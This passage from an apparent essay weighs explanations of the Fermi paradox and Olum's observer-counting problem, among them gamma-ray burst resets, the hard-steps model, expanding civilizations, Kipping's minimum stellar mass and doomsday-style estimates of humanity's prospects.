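Annis, an astrophysicist at Fermilab, proposed the threshold version of the idea, called the phase-transition hypothesis, in 1999. He compares the rise of intelligence to water freezing. Water stays liquid as it cools, then turns to ice below a threshold temperature. Similarly, galaxy-wide catastrophes could prevent intelligence from arising for billions of years until they became rare enough, after which it would arise in many places at about the same time.

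Annis estimates the rate of catastrophes from observed gamma-ray bursts. Astronomers saw about 300 a year, and by his count the observable universe contained about a billion galaxies, which gives an average of one burst per galaxy every 3 million years over cosmic history. If the rate has fallen exponentially with his timescale of 2.5 billion years, the present interval between bursts in a galaxy is about 220 million years. He explicitly assumes that every burst kills land animals throughout its galaxy.

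Annis uses brain size to estimate how long intelligence takes to evolve. Birds and mammals have brains about ten times as heavy as those of fish and reptiles of the same body mass. He allows about 100 million years for land animals of that complexity to evolve and another 100 million for one of them to become intelligent. The total, 200 million years, is close to the present interval between bursts, so the galaxy would be going through its transition now.

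This answers the Fermi paradox because the last burst would have reset evolution on land only about 10⁸ years ago. The galaxy could already contain many civilizations that have not had time to reach us. Annis expects them to fill the galaxy within another 10⁸ years.

The match between the two times, however, depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Annis calls his 2.5-billion-year timescale merely plausible. Repeating his calculation with the 5 billion years that Ćirković and colleagues later used shortens the present interval to about 20 million years, so intelligence should still be almost impossible. Current estimates give a longer interval. Sade and colleagues use Piran and Jimenez's results to derive an average of 0.88 lethal bursts per 500 million years at Earth's position, or one every 570 million years. If that rate had fallen as Annis supposed, the interval would have passed 200 million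 years about 2.6 billion years ago, leaving ample time for colonization.

The shorter lethal distance is a more serious problem for Annis's argument. It requires each burst to reset the entire galaxy, because a single planet that escapes could produce a civilization that colonizes all the others. If bursts harm only small regions, many planets escape for billions of years.

### The simulation and Carter's argument

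Vukotić and Ćirković turned Annis's idea into a Monte Carlo experiment, which is a simulation that draws random values and repeats the run to see what is typical. It used these inputs:

- Bursts occur at random, at an exponentially falling rate.
- Planets have the range of ages that Lineweaver estimated in 2001.
- Each planet needs between 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ years to produce intelligence.
- Each burst resets the clock on any given planet with probability Q, for which they tried 0.5 and 0.99.

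The 2007 paper calls the distribution of evolution times uniform, but when Ćirković and colleagues presented the experiment again in 2009, they said it was uniform in the logarithm. If the distribution were literally uniform, only one planet in a million would produce intelligence within 10 billion years, whereas with the logarithmic one a quarter would, before accounting for any resets.

The program counted planets that had produced intelligence at least once, even if that intelligence later destroyed itself. At a Q of 0.99, the count had plateaus, some lasting about a billion years, because nearly all planets restarted together after each burst, which correlated their histories. One plateau included the present age of the Solar System.

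Vukotić and Ćirković used this result against astrophysicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument about how often intelligence evolves. Carter compared the lifetime of a star with the time that intelligence typically takes to evolve. If the two are unrelated, they will probably differ greatly. Yet on Earth intelligence took about 4.5 billion years, roughly half the Sun's lifetime. If it typically evolved much faster than that, its late appearance on Earth would be hard to explain. If it typically evolves much more slowly, most stars die before it appears, and the few planets that do produce it must do so within their star's lifetime, as Earth did. Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare.

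Resets could also explain why intelligence arrived late. Evolution could be fast but keep having to start again, in which case intelligence might now be common. The plateaus support this only indirectly, because they show that planets' histories are correlated, while Carter's assumption concerns each planet and its own star. Ćirković and colleagues also cite Wilson's objection that one example is weak evidence of how long evolution usually takes. They say they aim to undermine Carter's argument, not to prove that other civilizations exist.

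Wilson's objection seems sound, but bursts are an unlikely explanation for the delay on Earth. For most of Earth's history life was microscopic, and Sade and colleagues argue that bursts could do little to it before there was an ozone layer. The astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested that a star's ultraviolet output affects how quickly a planet builds up protective ozone, which is a more promising link between the two timescales. A value of 0.99 for Q also requires every burst to affect almost the whole galaxy. Piran and Jimenez's estimate that 40% of planets receive a lethal dose in a billion years rules that out.

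### Could bursts solve Olum's problem?

Neither Annis nor Ćirković tested Annis's numbers against Olum's problem. The following calculation does so, assuming the numbers are right. If bursts are random and occur on average every T million years, the chance that at least 200 million years pass without one after any given moment is exp(−200/T).

| Time before present | Average interval between bursts | Chance of a gap of 200 million years |
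|---|---|---|
| Now | 220 million years | 40% |
| 2.5 billion years | 81 million years | 8% |
| 5 billion years | 30 million years | 0.1% |
| 7.5 billion years | 11 million years | about 1 in 10⁸ |

Gamma-ray bursts would have kept nearly all galaxies free of intelligence 7.5 billion years ago. But solving Olum's problem requires that almost no civilizations have become large at any time since, and even the 0.1% chance 5 billion years ago is a million times too high.

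Each burst also starts a new gap, so these chances add up. By the same formula, an average galaxy would have had four or five gaps of at least 200 million years that began more than 300 million years ago, early enough for intelligence to evolve and then colonize for 100 million years. If intelligence arose in every such gap, only about one galaxy in a hundred would not yet have had a large civilization, so bursts would not explain the Fermi paradox very well. They would explain it better if intelligence needed 400 million years to evolve, because about half of all galaxies would then not yet have had a large civilization. Annis considers that figure, which is the whole time that life has been on land, but rejects it as too long.

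A chance of one half would be enough to resolve the Fermi paradox, because it would be unsurprising to live in one of the galaxies that no civilization has yet filled. Ćirković adds, in *Cosmic Irony*, that a young civilization could hardly arise in a galaxy that others had already filled, just as nobody expects to find an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe. So any young civilization should expect its own galaxy to be mostly empty.

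Olum's problem remains because the observers in full galaxies must still be counted. Suppose that half of all galaxies are full and each of the others contains a thousand small civilizations. A full galaxy has 10¹⁹ observers and each of the others has 10¹³, so only one observer in a million lives in a small civilization. That share would reach one half only if no more than about one galaxy in a million were full, or one in a billion if each of the other galaxies had a single small civilization.

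Gamma-ray bursts are badly suited to meeting such a limit. Their average rate may fall everywhere, but bursts in one galaxy don't affect life in another, so some galaxies will have a long gap between bursts, and fill with life, much earlier than the rest.

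## What being early implies for typicality and for humanity's future

The last sentence of *Too Early?* uses the title in two senses. Ćirković concludes that it is too early in the history of the universe for Olum's problem to arise, because large civilizations do not yet contain most observers. He adds that it is too early in the history of research to say that astrobiology, or our understanding of observation selection effects, conflicts with what we see. The second claim is safer, because astronomers still know so little about life elsewhere that it would hold even if gamma-ray bursts turned out to be irrelevant.

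Ćirković measures earliness against the time that hostile conditions take to fade. He does not estimate how far we are through the period in which the universe can support life, or argue, as later authors do, that humans arose early in it. Suppose that galaxies became safe 50 million years ago and that every habitable planet will become uninhabitable 50 million years from now. It would then be too early for large civilizations, but humans would have arrived in the middle of the habitable period.

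### Observers who do not exist yet

Ćirković's answer can work only because he follows Olum in counting observers alive at the present cosmic time. In his model, the share of observers in large civilizations rises towards 1 over time. If we count everyone who will ever live, nearly all of them belong to large civilizations, and the question changes from why we are in a small one to why we live so early.

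Olum had already considered a version of his thought experiment about the letter in which the organizers add and remove people until each group reaches its final size. He thinks you should still be very surprised to find yourself in a small group, even though it could grow later. Ćirković could reply that if every group starts small and the experiment has only just begun, everyone now taking part is in a small group. That is true, but if far more people will join later, you should be surprised to be among the first.

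Ćirković quotes a forerunner of Olum's problem from the physicist J. Richard Gott, who in 1993 considered a "supercivilization" that accumulates an unlimited number of observers over time. Gott concluded that the fraction of ordinary civilizations that ever develop into one must go to zero, since otherwise people born on their home planet would be a vanishingly small minority. Pointing out that few civilizations have become large so far doesn't answer Gott, because his argument counts future observers.

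Ćirković argues that we know which epoch we live in and should use that knowledge. But we also know that our civilization is small, and if we use that fact too, Olum's puzzle disappears without any appeal to cosmic history. If we have to set aside our civilization's size to ask how probable it was, it seems we should set aside the date as well. Ćirković does not explain why we should use one fact and ignore the other.

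In an earlier manuscript, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković defends counting future observers. He argues that the basic equations of physics hardly distinguish past from future, so the difference between past and future observers lies in our perspective and our language. This argument counts against the possible reply that present observers exist and future ones do not.

### Is there a typical time?

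Ćirković and Balbi later offered a better defence, although they do not discuss Olum's problem. They argue that nobody can say what a typical time would be. A typical place is easier to define, because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. Astronomers can average a quantity over a large volume and compare the local value with the average. The same procedure for time would use

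⟨A⟩ = lim (t → t_max) (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ A(x) dx

where A is the quantity and t_max is infinite if the universe expands forever. Many quantities drop to zero after a finite time, and their average over infinite time is then zero too.

Ćirković and Balbi's main example is star formation. Dividing the gas in a galaxy's disc by the rate at which it turns into stars gives the time until the gas runs out. In a sample of 61 nearby spiral galaxies, this was typically less than 3 billion years. The typical time does not grow much when they allow for gas that dying stars return and gas that falls in from outside. Averaged over infinite time, the rate of star formation is zero, so by this standard anyone who sees stars forming lives at an atypical time. They argue that we can't simply restrict the average to the era of star formation, because small red stars will keep potentially habitable planets warm long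 after it ends. They compare assuming that the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than Ćirković and Balbi draw from it. The average number of living dinosaurs over infinite time is also zero, but palaeontologists can still say whether a particular dinosaur lived early or late in the group's history. Similarly, if the total number of observers who will ever live is finite, a randomly chosen one has a definite chance of living before any given date. The main difficulty is that we don't know how many observers will live in the future. Their argument is stronger on this point, because advanced civilizations could change their surroundings in ways that no present model covers.

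If they are right about time, their argument protects the 2006 paper. Nobody could then count observers across all epochs, but Olum's count across space at a single cosmic time would still make sense. However, citing Hartle and Srednicki, they also suggest that typicality in general has "very little inferential value" and is not a tool for choosing between models. Olum uses it that way when he rejects a picture of the universe because it makes us atypical. If typicality is such weak evidence, there was never much of a conflict to explain, and Ćirković's solution is unnecessary. To keep the solution, Ćirković would have to limit his scepticism to typicality in time.

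### How early are humans?

Astronomers can estimate how many habitable planets there will be, even if future observers may be impossible to count. In *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016) combined the star formation rate, extrapolated into the future, with the numbers and lifetimes of stars of each mass. They assumed that stars of every mass are equally likely to have a habitable planet and that life is equally likely on each such planet.

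Small stars dominate the result because they are numerous and the smallest last about a thousand times as long as the Sun. Life is most likely to exist around stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass, ten trillion years from now. Only about 0.1% of the total probability falls before the present. But if only stars close to the Sun's mass can host life, the present is the most likely time. Loeb and colleagues count planets rather than observers. They note that giving more weight to planets with larger populations would probably make the most likely time even later.

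Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, find that humans are early even under much stricter limits on habitability. They use the hard-steps model, which Carter developed from his argument about the rarity of intelligence. The model assumes that evolution had to pass several steps, each of which normally takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet habitable for twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce a civilization.

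The number of steps is estimated from Earth's history. On the rare planets where all the steps occur in time, the model predicts that they are evenly spaced on average, and that the time left over is about as long as each interval. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, so with n steps, each interval should be about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years.

- Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about 4 steps.
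- Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about 12.

Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate. Humans would then be among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some stayed habitable for over a trillion.

The gap between 4 and 12 shows how little we can learn from one planet's history. In 2025, Mills and colleagues challenged the model itself, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. On their view, the timing of human origins depended on when Earth's environment became suitable for each development, for example when it had enough oxygen. Hanson and colleagues accept that such waiting periods would reduce the number of hard steps. Without hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their enormous advantage, but they keep the simpler one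 that Loeb and colleagues calculated.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by arguing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently in empty surroundings must do so early. They estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and spread at more than half the speed of light, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see these civilizations because they spread so fast that they would arrive soon after their light. If one had started where we could now see it, it would probably have reached us already.

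This is very different from Ćirković's picture. If expanding civilizations already hold nearly half the universe and are as populous as Olum supposed, they contain almost all present observers, and Olum's problem returns in full. The deadline explains why a civilization like ours must begin early, but not why an individual would belong to a civilization that is just beginning when those that have expanded hold so many more people. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a random draw from the starting dates of civilizations, whereas Olum's problem is about a random individual.

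Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, considers our early date together with another oddity. About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim, yet we orbit a larger star. Kipping simulated a million stars and compared how well different explanations predict both facts:

- **A minimum mass.** If stars below some mass never produce observers, the two facts are about 1,600 times more probable than if they are due to luck.
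- **A limit on planets.** If planets can produce observers only for a limited time, our early date is less surprising, but it is still odd that we don't orbit a red dwarf. This does about 33 times worse than a minimum mass.
- **A universal deadline.** An end date for the whole universe, such as the one proposed by Hanson and colleagues, has the same weakness and does about half as well as a limit on planets.

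Kipping prefers to combine a minimum stellar mass with a planetary limit of 10 billion years, which agrees with geological estimates. The minimum is then at least 0.34 times the Sun's mass with 95% confidence, which excludes about two thirds of all stars, and at least 0.74 times with 68% confidence.

The factor of 1,600 measures how strongly the two facts favour a minimum mass over luck, not how probable a minimum mass is. Kipping also chose the two facts because they were known to be unusual, so Ho and Monton's worry about choosing a feature after seeing the data partly applies. But a minimum mass would be a natural explanation, and astronomers can test it indirectly by looking for signs of life around red dwarfs.

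Even if Kipping is right, he has explained only when and where civilizations begin. A large civilization could settle around red dwarfs where life never started, and its members would still vastly outnumber us.

### Humanity's prospects

*Too Early?* contains almost nothing about humanity's future. Ćirković expects our observations to change eventually, because we will either discover a large civilization or become one. He calls this "not a very pressing concern" even on the most optimistic timescales, and he does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

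Ćirković's answer nevertheless matters for humanity's prospects. If our civilization is small because almost no civilization ever grows, our own chance of growing is presumably about one in a billion. If it is small because it is early, our chance could be close to p_l0, his standard probability of at least 0.1, but only if the main obstacle is behind us. If gamma-ray bursts delayed intelligence everywhere and then became rare, existing civilizations would have ordinary prospects. But under Ćirković's own equation, the 10¹⁸-year timescale needed to solve Olum's problem would also make our chance about one in a billion.

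Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, calculate our prospects differently, starting from the doomsday argument, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, nearly all humans will be born after us, so our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will not spread. Let R be the total population of a long-lived civilization divided by that of a short-lived one. If a long and a short future seemed equally likely beforehand, the argument reduces the chance of a long one from one half to 1/(R + 1), or about one in a million when R is 10⁶.

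Gerig and colleagues suppose instead that the universe contains many civilizations, and that an unknown fraction f of them are long-lived. The chance that a random observer has a place as early as ours is 1/[1 + f(R − 1)], which falls as f rises. Our early place is therefore evidence that f is small. If P(f) describes how probable each value of f seemed beforehand, the chance that our civilization will be long-lived is

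P(L|D) = ∫ f P(f)/[1 + f(R − 1)] df ÷ ∫ P(f)/[1 + f(R − 1)] df

Here L means that our civilization is long-lived, D means that we are early, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. If we consider all values of f equally probable, the formula gives 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1). For R = 10⁶ this is about 7%, which is much lower than one half but much higher than one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the prior. In another example, half of all civilizations survive each threat they face, but nobody knows how many threats there are, and each possible number is three quarters as probable as the one before it. The chance of survival is 40% before taking our early place into account, and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ afterwards if R is 10⁹. Under this prior, the probability of 30 or more threats is only about 1 in 5,600. But if there are that many, so few civilizations survive that at least half of all observers have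 an early place like ours. Our early place is therefore strong evidence for many threats.

All of these calculations include people who have not been born yet. If we count only present observers, and existing civilizations are all too young to have spread, then everyone lives in a small civilization, no matter what fraction will later grow. We could then learn nothing about f from our own position, and we would have no reason to change our prior estimate of humanity's prospects. So whether we count future observers matters as much for estimating those prospects as for Olum's puzzle.

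The self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, would remove the pessimism even if future observers do count. It multiplies the probability of each value of f by the average number of observers per civilization, which is proportional to 1 + f(R − 1). Updating on our early place divides the probability by the same quantity. The two factors cancel, so P(f) is unchanged and the 7% in the first example returns to 50%. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about the assumption and leave it out of their calculations.

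Ćirković cannot use this escape, because he and Bostrom rejected Olum's defence of self-indication. They held that one can resist the doomsday argument without it. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković objects that the assumption would favour 10⁹⁹ observers per planetary system over 10⁹. This objection is weak because no planetary system has the energy to support 10⁹⁹ observers, and the assumption applies only when other things are equal. His more serious objection is that self-indication could outweigh the evidence from almost any experiment.

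Self-indication may not be good news for humanity in any case. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours theories with many small civilizations for each one that expands, and therefore a lower chance that any given small civilization will expand. They estimate that this chance would have to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy.
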